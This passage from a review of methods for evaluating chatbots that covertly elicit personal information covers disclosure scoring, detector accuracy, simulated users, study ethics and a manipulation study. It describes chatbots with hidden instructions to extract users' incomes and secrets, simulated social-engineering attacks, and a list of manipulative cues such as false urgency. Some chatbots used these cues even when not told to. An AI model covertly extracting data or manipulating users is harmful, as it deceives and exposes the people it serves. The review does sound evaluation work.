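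A plain count also gives equal weight to a hobby and a password. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each category by its sensitivity. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examined the personal information that AI agents pass to outside tools while carrying out tasks for users. An average request contained 5.88 personal items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Requests about personal matters contained the most items, but healthcare requests had the highest score for privacy exposure, which shows why a count may not be enough.

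Evaluators have no agreed set of weights. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, asked at least five people to judge which of two versions of a message better protected privacy. In more than half the cases, their agreement score was below 0.8 out of 1. Language models' judgments differed from people's, sometimes giving more weight to dates than to names. Evaluators should therefore publish the unweighted counts and show whether the ranking holds under several reasonable sets of weights.

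The next adjustment is for false answers. Zhan and colleagues could check only details that Prolific already held. Evaluators who apply the error rate for checkable details to the rest have to assume that people lie equally often about both. This may be wrong, since someone might give their real age but invent an income. A separate error rate for each category is better where the evidence allows.

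Finally, evaluators should subtract what an honest chatbot would have received. For one conversation, let $n_c$ be the number of different facts disclosed in category $c$, $f_c$ the fraction of them that are false, and $w_c$ the weight. The score is

$$D = \sum_c w_c\,n_c\,(1-f_c),$$

which means taking the true facts in each category, multiplying by the weight and adding up the results. The effect of the hidden instruction is then

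$$E = \bar{D}_{\text{tested}} - \bar{D}_{\text{benign}},$$

where the bars denote averages over conversations. The benign chatbot must have the same public task and similar users. A difference is also more stable than a ratio such as the "12.5 times" figure.

### An invented example

Suppose chatbot A collects an average of 12 items per conversation, half of them false, and chatbot B collects 8, 5% of them false. A has the higher count, but B obtains more true items, an average of 7.6 against 6.

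Now suppose that half of A's true items are sensitive, such as debts and illnesses, while nearly all of B's are ordinary, such as hobbies and job titles. If a sensitive item counts five times as much as an ordinary one, A again scores higher than B.

| Average per conversation (invented figures) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 12 | 8 |
| True items | 6 | 7.6 |
| True ordinary items | 3 | 7 |
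| True sensitive items | 3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted score, with sensitive items counting five times | 18 | 10 |

The weight needed to reverse the order is quite small. If a sensitive item counts $w$ times as much as an ordinary one, A leads when

$$3 + 3w > 7 + 0.6w,$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 1.67. Most people would probably accept a larger weight than that for a debt compared with a hobby, so in this case the choice between five and ten hardly matters. In a closer contest it could decide the result.

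Suppose an honest chatbot with the same task would receive two true items, both ordinary. Subtracting them leaves A with 4 extra true items and a weighted score of 16, and B with 5.6 extra items and a weighted score of 8. Neither ranking changes, because A and B lose the same amount. But the baseline can change the ranking of chatbots with different tasks. For example, a medical chatbot that obtains ten facts when an honest one would obtain nine has extracted fewer extra facts than a study adviser that obtains five when an honest one would obtain one.

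The score still doesn't show how far the operator can trust the answers. A's operator has twelve answers per user and can't tell which six are true. That may not matter to someone choosing whom to approach with a scam, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to answer a bank's security questions. An evaluation should therefore report the share of answers that are true beside the total.

### Measuring what users overlook

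The Scharff researchers' measure of underestimation becomes simpler for a chatbot that starts with no information about the user, because there are no known facts to leave out. If $R$ is the set of facts the user stated and $\hat{R}$ the set she believes she stated, her underestimate is

$$U = |R| - |\hat{R}|.$$

A user who stated nine facts and believes she stated six has a $U$ of 3. A negative $U$ means she overestimated. If the chatbot has customer records or remembers earlier conversations, evaluators need the original version of the measure.

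The difference $U$ can hide mistakes that cancel out. A user who forgets three facts and wrongly remembers giving three others has a $U$ of zero. Evaluators should also report the number of stated facts the user forgot, $|R \setminus \hat{R}|$. Users forget things after honest conversations too, so only forgetting beyond the level seen with a benign chatbot is evidence that the tested chatbot concealed anything.

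How evaluators ask for the estimate also affects it. A checklist may remind users of facts they had forgotten, while an open question partly tests their memory. Open answers also vary in detail. When May and Granhag asked participants to write down what the interviewer already knew, some gave the exact date of the attack and others wrote only that the interviewer knew the date. The researchers counted either answer as one theme, and two people who independently scored a sample agreed closely. The same method would work for disclosures, as long as evaluators score the transcript and the user's answers at the same level of detail.

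$U$ measures only whether the chatbot hid the amount, not whether it hid its purpose or the fact that it was seeking information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked participants what they thought a chatbot with a hidden aim was trying to achieve, then revealed the answer. An elicitation test could ask the same question, and someone who doesn't know which chatbot the user spoke to could compare the user's answer with the hidden instruction.

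### Testing whether the chatbot needed the fact

The attempt rate counts only messages that seek unnecessary facts, so evaluators need a way to decide which facts are necessary. Zhou and colleagues made data minimisation testable by removing a personal detail from the user's message and checking whether the model's answer got worse.

Their method allows three treatments for each personal detail. The software can keep it, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." instead of "New York"), or replace it with a placeholder. The search begins with the most private version of the message that might work and gradually restores details until the model's answer is as good as its answer to the original. Formally, it looks for the version $x'$ of a message that solves

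$$\max_{x'} \text{Privacy}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Usefulness}(x') \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality. Before judging an answer, the software puts the original details back wherever the placeholders appear. This means a model can draft a letter without knowing the recipient's name.

The researchers tested nine models on 315 real messages to chatbots and 218 medical and legal exam questions. For the real messages, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the personal details in their original form. It could do without 85.7% entirely, and a vaguer version was enough for the rest. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 69.7% in their original form. The researchers had chosen messages rich in personal details, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversations, but they do show that the amount of detail needed depends on the model as well as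 the task. Evaluators should use a capable model as the standard, because otherwise an operator could justify intrusive questions by choosing a weak model.

Zhou and colleagues found that models are bad at judging which details are necessary, though asking them would take less work than testing. When the models had to predict what could be left out without trying it, they tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them without harm. On the medical questions, nearly all of their predictions revealed more than the minimum found for GPT-5. A model judge may therefore accept a study adviser's question about the student's employer because the answer seems relevant, even if the study plan would be just as good without it.

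The removal test still uses a model judge for real messages, where GPT-4o decided whether the answers had got worse. But comparing two answers is a narrower task than guessing what a model needs.

Evaluators also need to adapt the test before applying it to a chatbot's questions. Zhou and colleagues tested facts that users had already written down, but a chatbot has to ask before it knows whether the answer will matter. If a patient takes no other medicines, removing that fact may not change the advice, but the question was still necessary because another patient might have named a drug that interacts with the treatment. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with a range of plausible answers and count a question as unnecessary if removing the answer hardly ever makes the advice worse. By that standard, the medicine question is necessary but the question about the student's employer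 is not, because the plan should work as well for a student at a supermarket warehouse as for one at a hospital with the same shifts.

### How accurately software finds disclosures

Researchers check a labelling tool by comparing its labels with a person's. The percentage of matching labels can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people read 100 chatbot messages and each marks 10 as attempts. Choosing at random, they would still agree on about 82, mostly because both would leave the same messages unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

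$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two people agreed on 90 messages, kappa would be $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model adapted to extract specified facts from text. They ran it on their own computers so that no participant's conversation had to leave the university. One researcher labelled 60 conversations by hand, five for each chatbot and 1,612 turns in total. NuExtract's labels agreed with the researcher's at a kappa of 0.818, compared with 0.32 for Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool.

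A kappa of 0.818 is good enough for comparing groups, which is how Zhan and colleagues used the tool, but less good for stating how many facts a person revealed. The kappa also rests on one person's labels. The comparison between groups could still be wrong if the tool made different mistakes with different chatbots. For example, people told stories to the reciprocal chatbot, and software may find facts less easily in stories than in direct answers. A separate agreement score for each chatbot would show whether this happened.

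Other studies suggest that both people and models are fairly consistent in judging what a user gave away. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two researchers who labelled disclosures reached an agreement score of 0.85 on the fifth of the data they both read. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), two people and the small model GPT-4o-mini rated how far 900 simulated attempts to extract sensitive information had succeeded. Agreement among the three was 0.796, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Because that figure combines all three raters, the model could have agreed less well with the two people than they did with each other. All the conversations they rated were also malicious.

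### Why attempts are harder to label

People agree much less when they label covert tactics. In a study by Smith and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 messages from their manipulative chatbot. A language model given the same task did little better than chance.

| What the raters labelled | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Users' disclosures, 103 categories | NuExtract and one researcher | 0.818 |
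| Users' disclosures, 103 categories | Presidio and one researcher | 0.32 |
| Users' disclosures, six categories | Two researchers | 0.85 |
| Success of an attack, three levels | Two people and GPT-4o-mini | 0.796 |
| Manipulative tactics and hidden incentives | Two researchers | 0.352 to 0.486 |
| Manipulative tactics and hidden incentives | Language model and the researchers | 0.010 to 0.106 |

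These studies used different conversations and labels, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between disclosures and covert tactics is large enough to matter, and it is consistent with a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, in which a model judge of manipulative cues matched human labels only 57.3% of the time.

A disclosure is stated in the text, so if the student writes that she earns £1,400 a month, two readers need only agree that this is her income. To recognise an attempt to elicit information, they have to decide why the chatbot wrote something and whether the task required it. A sympathetic remark about night shifts, for example, could be kindness, a way of learning her wages, or both. The evidence may also be spread over several messages, and a chatbot that is good at covert elicitation will produce messages that readers tend to overlook.

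Open requests are much easier to code. Two researchers on Zhan and colleagues' study coded conversations for features such as how often the chatbot asked for personal information and whether users objected, and they agreed at 0.84 on a sample of 60. Smith and colleagues may have had difficulty partly because their scheme had 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. Evaluators of elicitation could ask readers a simpler question, such as whether a message would help the chatbot learn the user's income, and then use the removal test to decide whether the task required it. Readers wouldn't need to decide whether the message was flattery or an appeal to reciprocity. This should raise agreement, but evaluators would have to test it.

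Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by having the chatbot plan each message before writing it, with at most one tactic and one hidden incentive per message, and they took their labels from these plans. Evaluators who build their own test chatbot can also have it list in its plan the facts each message is meant to elicit. However, the message may not follow the plan, and evaluators have no such plan to read when they test somebody else's chatbot.

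### Automatic detectors

Kumarage and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a whole conversation as an attack. Their system, SE-VSim, generated 1,350 conversations between language models. In 900 of them, a model posing as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency tried to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property from another model playing the victim. In the other 450, a model played the same roles without a malicious aim.

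GPT-4o labelled 57.8% of the test conversations correctly without examples and 66.8% after seeing one malicious and one innocent example. (The paper lists GPT-4o in its results but mentions the smaller GPT-4o-mini in its description of the experiment.) The best system reached 81.3%. It used several models to examine different aspects of the conversation, but it also had a description of the victim's personality, which an evaluator reading a stranger's transcript would not have.

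Two detectors with nearly the same accuracy made opposite kinds of errors. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half of the test conversations were malicious, as the scores suggest, GPT-4o working without help caught only about 16% of the attacks and raised almost no false alarms, so it would make almost every chatbot look safe. Llama 3 8B, given two examples, had an accuracy of 58.0%, but it caught about 89% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 73% of the innocent conversations, so it would make almost every chatbot look dangerous.

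Failed attacks were easier to detect, because attackers who were making no progress tended to keep asking openly for the information. Partial successes, in which the attacker had built trust but hadn't yet obtained the information, were the hardest to detect. This is a serious problem for an evaluation, because a detector with the same weakness would score a clumsy chatbot worse than a skilful one.

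Newer models do better on a related task. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 simulated conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams in which someone asked for application documents and a fee. At up to five points in each conversation, a model chose whether to let the user continue, suggest a check, issue a warning or stop the exchange. They counted any choice except letting the user continue as an intervention. The model also had to identify what was wrong, for example that the contact had no connection with the property.

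| Model | Scams with an intervention | Legitimate conversations with an intervention | Scams correctly diagnosed at the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every scam it caught, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also intervened before the scammer made the harmful request. But in scams where the contact had no real control over the property, it intervened in 51 of 60 and correctly diagnosed only 16 at that point. Intervening without a correct diagnosis may be enough to protect a renter, but an evaluator counting attempts also needs to know which fact the chatbot was trying to get.

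These results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would detect a study adviser's questions about income. A rental scam relies on a false claim or an improper request, and Xu and colleagues built their cases so that the evidence pointed to a single fault. A chatbot may covertly elicit information without making any false claim or improper request. The scammers' messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a chatbot can change its approach when a user hesitates.

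False alarms matter most when attempts are rare. Suppose a detector flags a fraction $s$ of the conversations that contain attempts and a fraction $e$ of those that don't. If the true share with attempts is $p$, the share it flags is

$$q = sp + e(1-p).$$

With GPT-4o's rates from the rental test, an honest chatbot would have 20% of its conversations flagged, and one that made attempts in a tenth of them would have 23.5% flagged. Telling the two apart would take a large sample. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, the figures would be 1.7% and 11.2%. Evaluators can estimate the true share by rearranging the equation to $p = (q-e)/(s-e)$, but only if they have measured $s$ and $e$ on conversations like the ones they are testing. If they measured $s$ on clumsy attempts, the correction would underestimate how often a subtler chatbot makes attempts.

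## Can a test be run without collecting real people's secrets?

Evaluators need conversations in which to count attempts or disclosures, and the most realistic ones are the hardest to obtain ethically. They could measure how much the study adviser extracts by letting students use it without telling them its purpose. But the students would then reveal real debts and home towns to someone who had misled them, which is the harm the test is meant to prevent. Invented secrets would avoid that harm, but people may not guard an invented debt as they would a real one.

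Some researchers replace people with simulated users, and others give participants invented secrets to protect. A third group lets participants talk about their real lives and explains the full purpose of the study only afterwards.

### Simulated users

Staab and colleagues simulated the conversations in 2023 because testing real people "would raise serious ethical concerns". GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot acted as an engaging conversation partner with the hidden task of finding out the user's age, sex and place of residence. The user followed one of 20 invented profiles and was told not to reveal any of the private information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right for 59.2% of the facts (60.3% for place of residence, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

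Some of those guesses would have been right by luck. If half the profiles were men, a chatbot that always answered "male" would score 50% on sex. In the paper's tests on Reddit posts, an age counted as correct if it was within five years. If the same rule applied here and the ages were spread evenly from 20 to 65, one fixed guess would be right about 24% of the time. A fixed guess at the city would almost always be wrong. On these assumptions, guessing alone would score about 25% overall, so the chatbot did learn something, most clearly about location. The evidence on sex is weak, because the chatbot beat guessing by fewer than four of the 20 profiles.

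The published transcripts give another reason for caution, because both the chatbot and the simulated users sometimes relied on gender stereotypes. The chatbot took shovelling snow as a hint that one user was a man, and it leaned towards "male" for a woman physicist because she did research and was thinking of learning to code. One simulated man opened with "oi mate" and later called himself a bloke. When the same model writes the clues and interprets them, it may guess a simulated user's traits more easily than a real person's because the clues match its own stereotypes.

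The simulated users were also bad at keeping their secrets. One, from Auckland, recommended the city's war memorial museum and named a nearby range of hills. Another mentioned photographing the Frauenkirche, a Munich landmark. Someone determined to hide her city would be unlikely to give such clues, though someone with no such concern easily might, so the 60.3% for location is hard to apply to either.

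Staab and colleagues called the results similar to GPT-4's performance on real Reddit posts, and took this as a sign that their simulated users resembled real data. But GPT-4 scored 26 to 30 points higher on each of the three facts in the Reddit test. The gap is smaller in a fairer comparison, because the simulated users were modelled partly on the posts with the most obscure clues, where GPT-4 was right about 69% of the time. Even identical scores would show only that the clues were equally hard to interpret, not that people give such clues to a chatbot that is trying to elicit them.

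Later researchers have tried to build users who hold back more realistically. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, divide what a user knows into favourable, neutral and unfavourable facts, and assume that people tend to withhold the unfavourable ones. They took 1,000 Chinese criminal cases and had one model play the person in the case while another played a lawyer who needed the full story. A separate program learned by reinforcement which style of questioning the lawyer should use at each turn, such as an open invitation to talk, a narrow factual question or a challenge about a gap in the account. If $d_t$ is the distance between what the lawyer knows after turn $t$ and the whole truth, the program's reward was

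$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}},$$

the share of the remaining gap that the turn closed. Cutting the distance from 10 to 8 earns 0.2, and so does cutting it from 5 to 4, so the program still gains by pursuing the last few facts.

By the end of the conversations, the learned choice of styles had outperformed every fixed style. In the more detailed cases, open questions started slowly but later overtook narrower ones. A program can evidently learn to question simulated users better, but the experiment is a poor guide to people for two reasons. First, it rests on the assumption that users will reveal an unfavourable fact if the question is apt and specific enough, whereas a real person can understand such a question and still refuse to answer. Second, the score averages how closely each fact the lawyer collected resembles some true fact, so a lawyer who had learned one fact exactly would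 score higher than one who had learned twenty approximately.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) gives its simulated users looser rules. It draws their profiles from a health survey and instructs them to treat personal information as private by default. They should volunteer sensitive facts only when the conversation gives them a reason, and they may deflect questions or answer vaguely. The researchers reviewed whether the disclosures were plausible. This check is useful but weak, because a reader can find a conversation lifelike without knowing how many people in that position would have disclosed their diagnosis.

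### How simulated users differ from people

The best-documented fault of simulated users is excessive helpfulness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in a standard test of AI agents. The simulated users were "excessively cooperative" and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The tasks did not involve covert elicitation, but a user who cooperates too readily would probably also answer the study adviser too readily.

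Such a user could distort both main counts. She would raise the number of disclosures but might lower the number of attempts, because a chatbot doesn't need to elicit a home town that she named in her first message. Google DeepMind's manipulation study reported higher manipulation rates in synthetic dialogues, which suggests that a chatbot's own behaviour can also change when its partner is simulated.

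Simulated users can also be too suspicious. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could reproduce the results of 15 well-known studies of people's attitudes and behaviour. One test asked whether people give more truthful information when a website links to its privacy policy. When the researchers described each simulated person's general attitude to privacy, at least 99 in 100 gave false information with or without the link. When the description instead fitted the situation being tested, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it.

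Changing the description of simulated users can even reverse a result. John and colleagues found that people admit more on a frivolous-looking website than on an official one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this effect when given only each person's age, sex, education and income. When it was given a description written for the scenario instead, its simulated users trusted the official survey and treated the casual quiz as a threat. An evaluator could therefore unintentionally make a chatbot look harmless or dangerous by rewriting a few lines about the simulated users.

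Across all 30 tests, the models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better. The tests of behaviour are the most relevant to disclosure. On these, a score of 50 means that the simulated people behaved the same way in both conditions. The median was only 51.5, which by the paper's formula corresponds to a behaviour being about 15% more common in one condition than in the other. The score also keeps rising as the simulated effect grows, even if the effect in people was small.

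Those tests compared groups, whereas *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' answers. It used responses from 1,000 people in five earlier studies about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents, and gave nine models details such as each person's experience with AI and stated privacy concerns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people's answers 40.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 36.3% it reached without any information about the person.

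Giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 48.8%. Flemings and Annavaram caution that this comparison is unequal, because finding the most common answer requires seeing the participants' answers first. Many of the model's errors were small, and its score rises to about 63% if a neighbouring answer on a five-point scale counts as correct. Still, the models did worst on questions about health consultations, where mistakes about disclosure could matter most. They also did poorly with people who had a lot of experience with AI, perhaps because they overestimated how freely such people share.

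Simulated users can misrepresent individuals and still show which of two chatbots extracts more personal information, as long as the averages come out in the right order. But averages can hide the people most at risk. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users estimate an agent's performance poorly and obscure differences between demographic groups. If a chatbot extracted far more from older users than from younger ones, a test whose simulated users all behaved alike would not reveal the difference.

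A simulated user also loses nothing by disclosing personal information, so any caution it shows comes from its instructions and training. Real people are cautious in ways that simulations tend to leave out. In the London and Valencia trial, one participant gave a first name and labelled it "fictitious for safety reasons". Others gave an age range instead of an age, or said only that they came from a small city. If simulated users either tell the truth or say nothing, a test can't measure how much of the information a chatbot collects would be false or vague.

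These studies compare simulated users with people on questionnaires, described scenarios and practical tasks. No study appears to have compared how much simulated users and people reveal to the same chatbot on a useful scale when it covertly elicits personal information. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* came close, but its human pilot was too small. Until someone makes that comparison, the number of facts a chatbot obtains from simulated users is not an estimate of how many it would obtain from people.

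### People with invented secrets

The interrogation and telephone-fraud experiments avoided the dilemma by giving people made-up secrets to keep. Evaluators could test the study adviser the same way, by giving each participant a card listing a fictional person's employer, wage and home town, and asking them to play that person while getting help with an exam.

This design makes measurement much easier. The evaluator knows every fact on the card, so software only has to look for those facts, and any answer that differs from the card is false. Zhan and colleagues could check only a few kinds of detail. Researchers can also give every participant an equally sensitive secret, which they can't do when people talk about their own lives. If one chatbot gets more participants to reveal a wage than another does, the reason can't be that its participants were less embarrassed about their own pay. And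 since the secrets don't belong to real people, researchers can publish the transcripts.

Participants may still reveal real information. If the chatbot asks about something the card doesn't cover, such as a sister, the participant has to refuse, invent an answer or talk about a real sister. Someone playing a student from Carlisle may also describe her own commute in Leeds. Evaluators should write detailed cards, warn participants not to use facts from their own lives, and check the transcripts before sharing them. The design is also unsuitable for testing inference, because a participant's spelling and phrasing are clues to her own background rather than the one on the card.

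The design removes the reason for keeping the secret. Evaluators can partly replace that reason with money, as in the Norwegian military study, and could vary the payment to see whether people protect a fact more carefully when they would lose more money by revealing it.

The instructions also introduce a bias. Telling participants that a fact is secret warns them that someone may want it, and the student in the invented example had no such warning. If the instructions don't mention secrecy, participants may share everything on the card because they think that is their task. The design is therefore better for testing whether a chatbot can get information from someone who is on guard than for estimating what it gets from someone who isn't.

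### Real people who learn the purpose afterwards

Measuring how much people reveal about their own lives requires real people talking about themselves. Zhan and colleagues judged that participants would behave differently if they knew the study's purpose, so they used incomplete disclosure, in which researchers describe a study truthfully at the start but leave out its full purpose. They regard this as a very mild form of deception and note that earlier studies of online disclosure also used it.

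An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers followed a published checklist for studies that involve deception. They ran every chatbot on the university's own computers and encrypted the conversations, so no outside company received them. This limited the trial to models they could download. They could test GPT-4 only with made-up prompts, and it responded in much the same way. At the end, they told participants what the study was really about and why they had held this back. Participants could then withdraw and have their data removed without penalty.

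These precautions are serious, but participants still agreed only to chat with a chatbot, not to have it try to extract facts from them. The right to withdraw their data afterwards only partly makes up for that, and it depends on people remembering accurately what they said. Researchers could help by showing each participant a list of the facts the software found in the conversation before asking whether they can keep the conversation.

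The debriefing came at the end of the questionnaire, so anyone who left early might have missed it. Some people in the pilot studies stopped after chatting and never finished the questions, so the researchers added pop-up reminders to bring people back. It would be safer to send the debriefing to everyone who opened the chat, whether or not they returned.

The reciprocal chatbot is harder to defend as merely incomplete disclosure. It followed instructions to assure people of confidentiality, which was meant to get them to talk. The researchers protected the data, so the assurance wasn't empty, but participants didn't know it was one of the tactics being tested. Using a chatbot's reassurance to extract more information is a greater deception than leaving a purpose out of an information sheet.

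Participants also revealed details about friends and family, who hadn't consented to the study and couldn't withdraw from it. Removing names doesn't fully protect anyone. Zhan and colleagues point out that a career history with dates, including a doctorate, a promotion and a popular online course, may be enough to identify someone.

The number of people involved matters too. In the trial, 600 people completed the survey, after pilots that recruited 130. The researchers excluded 98 of the 600, mostly for failing attention checks or barely using the chatbot, so anything those people revealed contributed nothing to the results. This design is hard to justify unless it answers a question that no safer design can. The trial met that standard because it showed that many people lie to a blunt chatbot to protect themselves, which neither a simulated user nor someone reading from a card could have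 shown.

Evaluators could reduce how much private information participants expose by having the chatbot seek only facts that the recruitment company already holds, such as age and employment status, with participants' permission to use those records. Evaluators could then check every answer, and participants would reveal little new information. However, these facts are less sensitive than a debt or an illness, so the test would provide little evidence about the disclosures that could do the most harm.

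### Choosing and combining the designs

The right design depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot seek facts it doesn't need? | Simulated users | Users who volunteer too much leave it less to seek |
| Can it get a fact from someone who is trying to protect it? | People with invented secrets | Losing the secret costs them little |
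| How much do people reveal about themselves, and how much of it is true? | Real people, with incomplete disclosure | It collects real personal information |

Simulated users work well for testing whether a chatbot tries to elicit personal information, because the evidence is in the chatbot's own messages. They are also cheap enough to use in thousands of conversations, which evaluators need if attempts are rare. Simulated users may not behave like real people, so evaluators can run each test with several kinds, from talkative to evasive, and report the results for each kind separately. If a chatbot seeks personal information it doesn't need from every kind, that is a problem regardless of how real people behave.

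Estimating how many disclosures a chatbot elicits requires evidence from real people, but perhaps not for every chatbot. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) proposes measuring real people's decisions occasionally and using the results to ground simulated ones, because continuous measurement is costly and tires participants. An evaluator could similarly test a few chatbots on both people and simulated users, and many more on simulated users alone.

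For each chatbot $j$ tested both ways, let $E_j^{\text{people}}$ and $E_j^{\text{sim}}$ be the number of extra facts it obtains compared with an honest chatbot. The error of the simulation is

$$g_j = E_j^{\text{people}} - E_j^{\text{sim}}.$$

The estimate for a chatbot tested only on simulated users is $E^{\text{sim}} + \bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ is the average error. Suppose three chatbots obtain 5, 6 and 8 extra facts from simulated users, and 2, 3 and 5 from people. The simulation overestimates by three each time, so $\bar{g} = -3$, and a fourth chatbot that obtains 7 facts from simulated users would probably obtain about 4 from people.

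Suppose the three chatbots had instead obtained 2, 5 and 3 facts from people. The average error is still −3, but the individual errors are −3, −1 and −5. The estimate for the fourth chatbot is still 4, but anything from 2 to 6 would be consistent with those errors. The simulation also put the second and third chatbots in the wrong order, so it isn't reliable even for ranking them. Evaluators should publish the separate errors as well as the average correction, because the average alone doesn't reveal these problems.

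The human study should include chatbots as varied as those the evaluator wants to judge. If simulated users answer blunt questions that people would refuse, a correction based only on blunt chatbots would make a subtle one look safer than it is. Corrections may also differ between kinds of fact, because simulated users could reveal their hobbies about as often as people do but their incomes far more often. The evaluator could use invented secrets to find where the errors are largest, and ask people about their real lives only where the answer would change the verdict.

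A human study needn't include many chatbots, but it does need a fair number of participants. Zhan and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 462 people to detect medium-sized differences among their twelve chatbots. With only a handful of participants per chatbot, the human results could have larger errors than the simulation they were supposed to correct.

Any correction also applies to only one set of simulated users, who may behave differently if the underlying model changes or someone rewrites their descriptions. It fails altogether if a developer trains a chatbot against those same simulated users, as Wang and colleagues trained their questioner, because the chatbot may then learn which questions get answers from the simulation rather than from people.

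## How can a test separate what a model can do from what it tends to do?

In a test conversation, simulated or human users talk to a chatbot whose system prompt is written by evaluators. If the evaluators instruct the chatbot to find out users' incomes, the test measures capability, which is how much personal information a model can obtain when told to try. If they instruct it only to give study advice, the test measures propensity, which is how often the model tries to obtain personal information under given conditions, including when nobody has told it to.

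A model can be good at eliciting personal information without tending to do it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, one model might skilfully get users to reveal their incomes when told to, but never try otherwise. Another might often ask about users' home lives unprompted, but so clumsily that most people ignore the questions.

Capability results help developers and platforms guard against operators who might misuse a model. A developer can use them to decide how firmly to train the model to refuse instructions to covertly elicit personal information, and whether to let the public download it. A platform can use them to decide whether to inspect the system prompts of the chatbots it hosts. Propensity results show how the model behaves without such instructions. An honest company that builds a study adviser, for example, needs to know whether the model will start asking students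 about their wages without being told to.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, a model's failure to extract personal information shows a lack of ability only if the model was trying. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that tests of propensity often conflate propensity with capability or with a model's refusals.

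They also point out that more capability is always better for a task, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. They model the chance that a system does a task well as

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of what the task calls for, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number $a$ sets how sharply performance falls outside the limits, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their experiments covered tendencies such as risk aversion, and measures of propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. The same model fits inquisitiveness. A chatbot taking a medical history needs a lot of it and a study adviser needs a little, so evaluators shouldn't treat the model that asks the fewest questions as the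 best.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Research on manipulation offers the most developed template for measuring what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. About two thirds then discussed it with a chatbot that had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the system prompt also told the chatbot to use specified manipulative cues. In the other condition, the prompt specified no such cues and told the chatbot not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

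Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers could therefore measure propensity by counting cues in the chatbot's messages and efficacy by counting changes in belief and behaviour. They chose eight cues after consulting outside experts.

| Cue | What counts as an instance |
|---|---|
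| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or blaming it unfairly |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermining trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media |
| Doubt in one's own perception | Making someone distrust their memory, abilities or view of events |
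| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a quick decision by claiming that time or supply is short |

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. The belief percentages in the next table are calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" means that someone who started neutral or on the chatbot's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" applies to people who started on the other side.

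| Public policy condition | Responses with a cue | Belief strengthened | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert goal and instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 56% | 49% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 55% | 46% |
| Cards | Not applicable | 47% | 31% |

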